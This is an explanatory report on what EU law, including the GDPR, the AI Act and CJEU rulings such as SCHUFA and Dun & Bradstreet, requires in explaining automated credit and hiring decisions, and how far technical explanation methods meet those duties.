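# Explainability requirements in EU law and what AI explanation methods can deliver

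## Background: the EU rules on explaining AI and the terms they use

Several European Union (EU) laws require organisations to explain the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build or use, or the decisions they make with them. The most general are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. Two directives add rules for consumer credit and for platform work such as food delivery. Engineers usually try to comply by using explanation methods from computer science, such as Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, or saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output. These methods were not designed to meet legal duties, and it is unclear whether they do.

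Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because her score, from a model the bank bought from a software company, falls below its threshold. She needs enough information to check whether the data about her were right, to decide whether to contest the refusal, and perhaps to see what she would have to change before applying again. The loan officer needs to decide whether to trust the score or overrule it. The score may be less reliable for her if, for example, she has a short credit history because she has just arrived from another country. A regulator needs to find out how the model treats thousands of applicants, whether it puts some group at a disadvantage without a lawful reason, and whether the bank and the software company made the checks the law requires. Error rates by age group would be useful to the regulator, but they wouldn't help the woman understand or contest her refusal.

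The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, cites a similar worry as a reason for regulating AI. It says on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

### From one ethical principle to several duties

The policy began with ethics guidelines. In June 2018 the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it to write these guidelines, along with recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019. They listed "explicability" among four ethical principles and transparency among seven practical requirements. Transparency covered traceability (records that let someone reconstruct how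 a decision came about), explainability, and openness about the system's limits. According to the summary on the page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an explanation of a system or its decisions should be tailored to whichever stakeholder receives it. The group accepted that when nobody can explain why a model produced an output, other measures such as traceability and auditing may have to replace an explanation.

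None of this was legally binding. The Commission outlined binding rules in a White Paper in February 2020 and published a full draft act in April 2021, according to the legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The Council, which represents the national governments, settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament in June 2023. According to europeansources.info, they reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act was signed on 13 June 2024. In 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before most of its explanation duties had begun to apply.

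The AI Act splits the single ethical demand into separate provisions, and no article simply requires AI to be explainable. The European Commission's *Article 13* page covers the software company and the bank. It says a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must also describe, "where applicable", its technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain the output. The在 words "where applicable" may be what remains of the expert group's concession. Article 86 covers the bank and the applicant, and gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. The older GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

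Regulators depend mostly on documents. Under Article 77 as amended in 2026, a national body, such as one that enforces equality law, can obtain the documentation it needs from the market surveillance authority, the national office that enforces the Act. That authority can request the documentation from the software company or the bank.

Different parties owe these duties to different recipients, so meeting one duty does not fulfil another. For example, the software company can fully comply with Article 13 even if the applicant never sees its instructions.

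### How far each kind of text binds

The GDPR and the AI Act are both regulations. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", in the closing words of the AI Act as reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 113* page. The same text therefore applies directly to a bank in Lisbon and a bank in Tallinn. A directive, by contrast, requires member states to achieve a result through their own national laws. The EU used directives for consumer credit and platform work, so people's rights in those areas depend partly on national wording. In a claim against a private bank, a credit applicant generally has to rely on the national law, not the directive itself.

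Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of reasons that come before the articles. They do not bind on their own, though authorities and courts read the articles in their light, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains. The history of one sentence in the AI Act brings out the difference. In the June 2023 version of the Act, as quoted in Mondaq's *The Legal Implications of Transparency Related to Artificial Intelligence*, an Article 4a listed transparency among the principles for all AI systems, and defined it as including "appropriate traceability and explainability". The final Act has nearly the same definition, but in recital 27. Had the article survived, the refused applicant could at least have argued that the bank's system breached it. Nobody can breach a recital. (The number 4a now belongs to an unrelated provision, on using sensitive data to detect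 bias.)

A harmonised standard is a technical document that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Following it is voluntary, but once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Other companies must show compliance some other way. Standards matter for explanation because Article 13 contains no number or test for "sufficiently transparent", and an engineer would naturally look for one in a standard.

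### Who owes what to whom

The AI Act assigns duties according to roles defined in Article 3. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the loan case, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own model is both. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes a provider if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a bank would become a provider if it bought a tool for targeting advertisements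 and began using it to grant loans.

Under the GDPR, a "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A provider or deployer may also be a controller, but isn't always. Recital 10 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) confirms that providers and deployers keep their data protection duties when they also act as controllers. The bank is normally both deployer and controller. If the software company never sees applicants' data, it is a provider but not a controller for the bank's lending, even if it was a controller when it trained the model.

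The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system (the GDPR's nearest term is "data subject"). The Act applies to affected persons located in the EU, but Article 3 does not define the term. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six primary categories of actor in that article, all of them involved in supplying or using AI systems.

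Most duties concerning explanation apply only to high-risk AI systems, and a system can become high-risk by two routes. Annex III lists uses, among them sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. A provider can argue that a system on this list poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people, as credit scoring does. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed this second route by limiting safety functions to those intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, and by moving machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 13 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into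 the machinery rules by August 2028.

### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, justification

Lawyers and engineers use these four words loosely, and Article 3 defines none of them. To distinguish them, suppose the bank uses a scorecard worth 100 points: 40 for an income above a set level, 30 for a clean payment record, 20 for two years in the same job and 10 for three years at the same address. It lends to applicants who score at least 65. The applicant meets the income and job criteria, but she missed a payment last year and has just moved, so she scores 60.

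This model is interpretable, since anyone who has the table can redo the sum. It need not be transparent, because transparency concerns who receives which information about a system, and the applicant receives none if the bank keeps the table secret. If the bank replaced the scorecard with a model made of several hundred decision trees and published the model's purpose, data sources and error rates, the new system would be fairly transparent, but no person could follow how it arrives at a score. It might still be explainable, if someone could give a reliable account, by other means, of why this applicant got this result.

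Justifying a decision means showing that it is acceptable, which is different from explaining how it was produced. "You lost 30 points for the missed payment and 10 for the move" fully explains how the scorecard produced 60, but it doesn't establish whether the bank may hold a recent move against anyone. If immigrants move more often than other people and the address adds little to the prediction, the rule might amount to indirect discrimination. Checking the arithmetic would not settle whether it does.

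A deployer can "interpret" an output in the sense of Article 13 even when the model itself is not interpretable. A loan officer with good documentation can know what a score of 60 means, how often such scores are wrong and when to distrust them, without being able to follow the computation.

The scorecard's computation is also its explanation. For the model with several hundred trees, engineers need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method generates by examining the model after it has produced its output. The explanation might list the inputs that lowered the score or state what would have reversed the refusal. Unlike the scorecard, it may differ from what the model computed.

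Explanations also differ in whether they cover the whole model or one decision. Income counts most in the scorecard overall, but it played no part in this refusal because the applicant got all 40 points for it. If the bank sent her the general ranking of factors, it would describe its model correctly but mislead her about her own case. She lost the most points for the missed payment, but she was only 5 points short, and a longer stay at her address would have added 10. Even with a simple model and a full account of the decision, the bank would still have to choose which of the two to name as the reason, and which it should name depends on what the explanation is for.

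### What recital 27 settles

*Recital 27* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses several of these terms in one sentence. It defines transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", makes people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and informs deployers of the system's capabilities and limitations and affected persons of their rights.

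The recital therefore treats explainability as a part of transparency, alongside traceability. It also distinguishes between audiences. For affected persons, it provides for information about their rights, which is less than the reasons for a decision. It does not include the 2019 demand to adapt explanations to the stakeholder.

The recital does not specify what counts as "appropriate", who must be able to understand the explanation, or whether a post hoc account is enough or the model itself must be interpretable. It does not use the terms "interpretability" or "justification". It attributes the definition to the expert group's guidelines, describes the principles in them as non-binding, and recommends putting them into practice "when possible". A lawyer could cite the recital to support a generous reading of Article 13 or Article 86, but not to establish a duty that neither article contains.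 *Recital 72*, from the same site, better supports a generous reading of Article 13. It presents transparency as a response to opaque and complex systems and says high-risk systems should be designed so that deployers can understand how they work, which is more than Article 13 itself requires.

### The timetable

Article 13 and the other requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for Annex I systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which would affect uses such as assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The Parliament and the Council agreed, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III deadline.

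| Date | What applies under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and most prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Provisions with no date of their own |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices |
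| 2 August 2030 | Last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, older ones included |

Private companies can keep older systems outside these duties for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a scoring model first sold in autumn 2027 without its provider ever having to meet Article 13. Since lenders retrain such models regularly, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change of design.

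The legislator gives its reasons for the delay in recitals 2 and 40 of the European Union's amending regulation. Standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that will supervise the Act. In the legislator's view, keeping the August 2026 date would have raised compliance costs without good reason. Neither recital suggests that the explanation duties were technically infeasible, and the amendment did not change the wording of Article 13. The standards may have been late partly because it is hard to agree on what "sufficiently transparent" means for an actual model, but the recitals do not discuss this.

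The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not apply to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. It does not change the GDPR either, because under Article 2(7) the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. An applicant whose bank turned her down in December 2026 could already invoke the GDPR.

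## Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision

An applicant whom a bank has refused can use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) use the same phrase. All three also require the controller to disclose that it makes decisions automatically and to state the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person.

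The duties cover the decisions described in Article 22(1), which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 22(3) adds safeguards where a controller relies on a contract or consent.

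| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the controller collects data from the person | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Yes |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When the controller obtains the data elsewhere | The same | Yes |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks, including after a refusal | The same | Yes |
| Article 22(3) | When an automated decision relies on a contract or consent | At least human intervention, a chance to state a view, and a way to contest the decision | Yes |
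| Recital 71 | As a guide to reading Article 22 | The same safeguards, plus "an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

Of these provisions, only the recital uses the word "explanation", and it is not legally binding. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, that it would in effect create a "right to explanation". They relied on the information duties in Articles 13 to 15 and on the safeguards in Article 22 and recital 71. They thought an explanation of a trained model should at least show how its inputs relate to its predictions, for example which features matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. They wrote for machine learning researchers and said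 little about how the articles and the recital fit together.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one particular decision, and argued that the GDPR requires only general information. Their argument has five premises:

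1. Only the articles create duties. A recital can guide how courts read an article but cannot add to it.
2. Article 22(3) lists human intervention, stating a view and contesting the decision. It does not list an explanation.
3. The omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament's earlier draft had put an explanation into the binding text and the final version left it out.
4. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller collects or obtains data, which is normally before any decision exists. The "logic involved" can then only mean the general workings of the system.
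5. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words, so it means the same thing.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They found the right in Articles 13 to 15, so they didn't need recital 71 to create a duty. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must at least help her use her other rights. They also doubted that the general workings of a system can be separated from a particular decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a complete account of the model, together with the person's data, also explains her result.

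That last argument works for the 100-point scorecard, because anyone who has the table and the applicant's data can recompute her 60 points. It works less well for a model with several hundred decision trees, because a complete account would be unreadable and a readable summary wouldn't be enough to recompute her score. The argument from the word "meaningful" doesn't have this weakness. Premise 3 is also uncertain, since legislators may drop a word because they think another provision already covers the point.

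### When a score counts as a decision

The information duties would be of little use if the company that knows the logic could say that another company made the decision. In July 2018 a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, asked TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA, the dominant German credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%, and the bank turned her down. She had no negative payment entries, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA told her what types of data it generally used but refused to reveal its formulas. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so she sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then referred questions to the Court of Justice of the EU.

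The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges held that the agency itself makes an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its score when they enter into, carry out or end contracts, even though SCHUFA could argue that it only calculates a probability and the bank decides. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

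The judges wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't, because it does not know how the agency calculated it.

The CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. Anyone who decides automatically must therefore show that one of the three exceptions applies. An Austrian case described in PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* gives an idea of what this takes. The credit agency KSV1870 could not show that any exception covered its scoring. Its customer Unsere Wasserkraft, an electricity supplier, succeeded with the contract exception. It received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month and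 calculated that checking them by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees. (That is about right for 6,000 applications. For 10,000 it would need about 30.)

Unlike SCHUFA, a software company that only sells a bank its scoring model does not compute scores from personal data that it holds, so the bank has to explain the score itself.

### The ten-euro phone contract

After SCHUFA settled who must explain an automated decision, the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy.

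In 2019, the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. It found that CK could not understand how the agency had arrived at her score, because the agency had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but CK got no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. The agency's disclosure was also odd, since the score it gave CK showed very good credit standing, while the phone operator had received the opposite result.

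CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and the six months after hers. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires that much disclosure.

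The CJEU began with the wording, which varies between languages. The Dutch text refers to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the German and English terms can mean both intelligible and valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. They then turned to Article 12(1), which requires information to be given in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Finally, they considered the purpose of the information, noting that people cannot properly contest a decision under Article 22(3) without first understanding the reasons for it.

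From this the judges concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and it contradicts premise 5 of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. Their first premise still holds, at least formally, because the judges based the right on an article and used recital 71 only to interpret it. By then the EU had also put a right to explanation directly into binding law, in Article 86 of the AI Act.

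#### Why a formula is not enough

According to the CJEU, a controller cannot meet its duty by merely handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose an agency computes the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₀x₄₀, and sends CK the 41 coefficients. To understand her score from them, she would have to know how the agency turned her address and date of birth into numbers, and then work out which of the 40 terms had lowered it.

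The judges objected to complex formulas and to "mere" communication, so a bank could probably still send its applicant the four-line scorecard with her points filled in, since she can understand it.

Complexity does not excuse the controller either. A bank that cannot say how its model reached a result still owes the explanation.

#### Showing how different data would have changed the result

The CJEU's one concrete suggestion was that, for profiling like that of CK, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. Engineers call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank could write to its applicant, "With three years at your present address you would have scored 70, and we lend from 65."

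The judges stopped short of approving this inexpensive method, though companies will want to read their remark as approval. They left the finding to the Vienna court, and their remark concerns whether the information is transparent and intelligible. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The controller must still describe the procedure and enable the person to understand which of her data it used. The sentence about the address is true but omits the missed payment, which lowered the applicant's score by 30 points. If the bank sent nothing else, she wouldn't learn that it had used her payment record.

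The provisional English version of the judgment requires that the person can understand which data the controller used. But the press release adds "and how they have been used", and the Wiesbaden court did the same when it later applied the ruling in German, the language of the case. A controller that only lists its inputs therefore risks explaining too little.

#### Whether the explanation has to be true

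The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible explanation that does not match the computation. The CJEU applied this to the contradictory scores, so if the profiling behind the refusal differed from what the agency had told CK, the agency must explain how it obtained the real result and why the two differ.

CK herself can check less. She can verify her input data, because the opening words of Article 15(1) give her access to them. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list, and without the other people's scores she can hardly test whether the explanation she receives matches the model. A supervisory authority can test this, because Article 58 entitles it to all the information it needs. In practice, an applicant who suspects that an explanation is false will have to complain to the authority or go to court.

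#### Trade secrets

Under recital 63, a person's right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting them must not lead to a refusal of all information. Austrian law, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

A controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The controller cannot simply tell the person that its method is secret. Dun & Bradstreet might, for example, show the authority its exact weights, while CK learns only which factors counted most against her.

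### Opaque models and effective remedies

The CJEU had addressed the problem of opaque models earlier, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), where a Belgian human rights organisation challenged a scheme for screening airline passengers. An EU directive requires airlines to pass booking data to national police units, which compare them with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to select people for closer checks. The court held that, because the criteria must be set in advance, the units may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.

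They also worried more generally, as Verfassungsblog (2023) discusses, that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program arrived at a match. This may deprive people of the effective judicial remedy that Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. Passengers need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court.

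The ruling interprets a security law, not the GDPR, and its wording is tentative ("might" and "may"). It does not forbid lenders to use machine learning. But combined with *Dun & Bradstreet*, it leaves them few options. If complexity doesn't excuse a lender from explaining a decision, and people must understand a decision to contest it, then a lender shouldn't let a model decide alone when nobody can reliably explain its results. The lender would have to choose a simpler model, find an explanation method that is faithful enough to the model, or have a person actually make the decision.

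### What national courts have made of it

The Wiesbaden court ruled in OQ's own case in late 2025 that SCHUFA's answer to her had been inadequate. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must list the factors in her score from most to least influential and explain how changes in her data would alter it. It must also say why those data predict repayment, whether information about her neighbourhood played a part, and why 85.96% counted as "significantly increased to high risk". Without that last explanation, most people would take 85.96% for a good score. SCHUFA can keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce that reproduced the court's press release, reports that the explanation must be individual rather than abstract or general.

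The judges were not persuaded by SCHUFA's secrecy argument, partly because SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would move to a public score with twelve criteria and fixed points that consumers can add up themselves. The ruling obliges only the Hessian authority to act, and the court allowed an appeal.

Other courts have granted claimants less information. One Bavarian ruling, published in the state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), denied a claimant any information on the scoring logic because there was no automated decision under Article 22, and accepted that the algorithm was a trade secret. Another, also in Gesetze Bayern (2025), refused to order disclosure of the parameters and weights. Refusing to order disclosure of the exact weights is compatible with *Dun & Bradstreet*, but accepting a company's claim of secrecy without examining the protected information would be harder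 to defend.

In Austria, the dispute is now about whether there was a decision at all. A man had asked a credit agency in 2021 about its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, and the Federal Administrative Court considered it enough that such scores are decisive for the agency's customers in general. The agency appealed, questioning whether it was enough that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". In June 2026, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned the ruling because the right to information depends on a concrete decision that had legal or similarly significant effects on the man, and the lower court had made no findings about one.

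I would expect this requirement to matter most where nobody sends a refusal letter.

In the mail-order case, for example, an online shop may respond to a low score by not offering payment by invoice. The customer may never learn that there was a decision, let alone be able to prove it. A German court, LG Bayreuth, eased a related burden in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) by presuming that a company that pays for a score relies on it heavily, unless the contrary is shown. That presumption helps to prove reliance on the score, but a claimant in Austria would still need to identify a concrete decision.

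### Fines

Authorities can also punish a missing explanation without a lawsuit. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (September 2025), the Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing and, when they asked why, did not give them sufficient information about the logic. It accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures.

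The Berlin authority had fined a bank 300,000 euros in May 2023, also over an automated credit card rejection, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. Both sums are far below the GDPR's ceiling for violating people's rights, which is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Hamburg authority did not publish the inadequate answers, so other lenders can learn from the case that they risk a large fine for a poor explanation, but not what an adequate explanation would contain.

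### The proposal to amend Article 22

The Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in an omnibus on data law separate from the one that amended the AI Act. Its draft turned the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may take them. It also specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Under that rule, Unsere Wasserkraft would have had little need for its calculation about 18 employees. The proposal would have made automated decisions easier to justify, but it did not remove the duty to give meaningful information about their logic.

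The change has met resistance. An early Council compromise draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft report in Parliament from June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft.

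The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, against the votes of Germany, Austria and Estonia. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the Council's changes on AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but mentions none on automated decisions. Negotiations between the institutions can start once Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The present Article 22 applies until the negotiations finish.

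### Tests an explanation must pass

The duty to explain arises once a controller has taken a solely automated decision that significantly affects someone. A score on which a lender relies heavily can be such a decision. The explanation must pass the following tests, which come from the CJEU unless another court is named.

1. **Data used.** The person can tell which of her personal data went into the decision and, on the safer reading, how the controller used them.
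2. **Truth.** The account describes the procedure and principles actually applied. The CJEU set no tolerance for approximations, so it is open how far a post hoc explanation may deviate from the model.
3. **Her own result.** The account explains the outcome in her case. A general description of the scoring system fails, as the Wiesbaden court spelled out.
4. **Influence.** The Wiesbaden court also requires a ranking of the factors and a statement of how changes in the data would alter the score. Courts elsewhere may ask for less.
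5. **Readability.** A person without technical training can follow it. A complex formula fails on its own, and so does a log of every computing step.
6. **Use in a dispute.** She understands the reasons well enough to state her view and contest the decision. An applicant who hears only about her address cannot object that the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake.
7. **No exception for complexity.** The controller owes the explanation however complicated the model is.
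8. **Secrets.** If the controller withholds something to protect a trade secret or another person's data, it has submitted that information to the authority or court, which decides what she may see.

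## Transparency that lets a deployer interpret the output

A bank that buys its credit-scoring model can explain a refusal only if the software company has told it enough about the model. Article 11 and Annex IV of the AI Act list what a provider must document about a high-risk AI system, and Article 13 sets out what it must pass on to deployers such as the bank.

Tools for screening job applications are also on the high-risk list. Suppose a retailer buys one that gives each CV a score from 0 to 100. The provider trained it on past applications to predict whether a recruiter would invite the applicant to an interview. One applicant has eight years of relevant experience and a two-year gap in employment. She scores 58, and the retailer usually invites people who score at least 70.

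### The wording of Article 13(1)

Under the text published by the European Commission, providers must build transparency into the design and development of high-risk systems. A system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to be able to "interpret a system's output" and put it to appropriate use. Improving the manual for a finished product may therefore not be enough.

Transparency is "sufficient" if the deployer can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The next sentence adds that the type and degree of transparency should help the provider and deployer meet their obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) lists deployers' obligations, which include following the instructions, ensuring human oversight, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. The duty to explain a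 decision to the person it affects is not in Section 3 but in Article 86, which is in another chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it need not equip the retailer to answer the applicant. The retailer could reply that it isn't using a score appropriately if it cannot meet its own legal duties when it relies on that score.

Schnurr, a professor of information systems, distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "interpret", and the phrase "a system's output" fits both. In the broad sense, a recruiter understands how the tool generally works, for example that it predicts what past recruiters would have done rather than how well someone will do the job. In the narrow sense, she understands why this CV scored 58, or what would have raised its score to 70.

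To use the score appropriately, she must also know when to disregard it. The tool may misread CVs laid out in two columns, or be unreliable for people changing careers. Schnurr infers from the references to interpretation that the people who work with the system on the deployer's behalf must be able to understand it, so it would not be enough if only the retailer's data scientists could.

### Two duties that apply "where applicable"

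Article 13(3) lists the minimum content of the instructions for use. Two of its points directly concern explanation, and both begin with "where applicable". Point (b)(iv) requires the instructions to cover the system's technical capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". Point (b)(vii) requires information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

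Point (iv) requires the provider to describe any ability the system has to help explain its output. If the CV tool has a panel showing the main reasons for a score, the instructions must cover it; otherwise, the provider will say that the point doesn't apply. The drafters seem to have used "where applicable" for things that a system either has or lacks. In the neighbouring points on performance for particular groups and on input data, they wrote "when appropriate", which calls for a judgement about need. That makes it harder to read "where applicable" as "where the use calls for explanations".

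This reading does not fit point (vii). Article 13(1) already requires every high-risk system to let deployers interpret its output, so the information they need to do so can hardly be optional. The qualifier may be meant for outputs that need no guidance, such as a count of years worked.

A provider that includes a panel of reasons takes on a further risk, because Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be correct. If the panel only approximates the model, instructions that present it as the reasons for the score are arguably incorrect.

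AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, reads point (iv) more broadly in its guide to Article 13. It says the instructions should, if required, describe the features and parameters the system uses to make decisions, so that deployers can evaluate the model's internal logic. It also recommends counterfactual explanations under both points. The guide is not binding, and Article 13 does not use the words "internal logic".

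### From the technical file to the recruiter

The provider's technical documentation contains much more than the instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must prepare it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It lets national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that certify products) assess whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

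The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the file must contain. The provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". For the CV tool, the provider would state that the model predicts past recruiters' invitations, and perhaps that job titles count for more on average than gaps in employment. The provider would also record trade-offs, such as choosing a complex model over a simpler one because it was more accurate. Signed test reports would show how often the model errs and whether it might discriminate.

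Article 11 gives the retailer no right to see this file. The retailer receives the instructions, which partly overlap with the file. Schnurr sees advantages in passing on only selected and aggregated information, because it is easier to understand and withholding the rest can protect trade secrets.

| What the retailer may want to know | Technical file | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | Yes | Yes, if recruiters need it to interpret the score |
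| Which inputs matter most on average | Yes | Only if recruiters need it to interpret the score |
| How accurate the tool is overall | Yes, with test reports | Yes |
| How accurate it is for older applicants | Yes | "When appropriate" |
| Why the provider did not use a simpler model | Yes, if it made such a trade-off | No |
| Why this applicant scored 58 | No | No, but they must describe any function that explains scores |

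With good instructions, the recruiter might learn that past recruiters invited about four in ten applicants with scores near 58, and that the tool often misjudges people who return from a long break. That may prompt her to reread the CV, but she still wouldn't know whether the break lowered this applicant's score. If the tool had marked the applicant down for a job title in another language, the warning about breaks would lead the recruiter to check the wrong part of the CV.

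It is also possible that nobody outside the software company read the file before the sale. According to recital 43 of the EU's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which outside certification is currently relevant. The provider of a CV tool assesses its own compliance, and an authority may never ask for the file.

The retailer would learn more if it sold or used the tool under its own name, because it would then become the provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the software company would have to give it sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. But the retailer would also take on all of a provider's duties.

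Sometimes the provider doesn't have the information either, for example because it built the tool on another company's language model. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Until these duties take effect in December 2027, a retailer that wants this information has to negotiate for it in the purchase contract.

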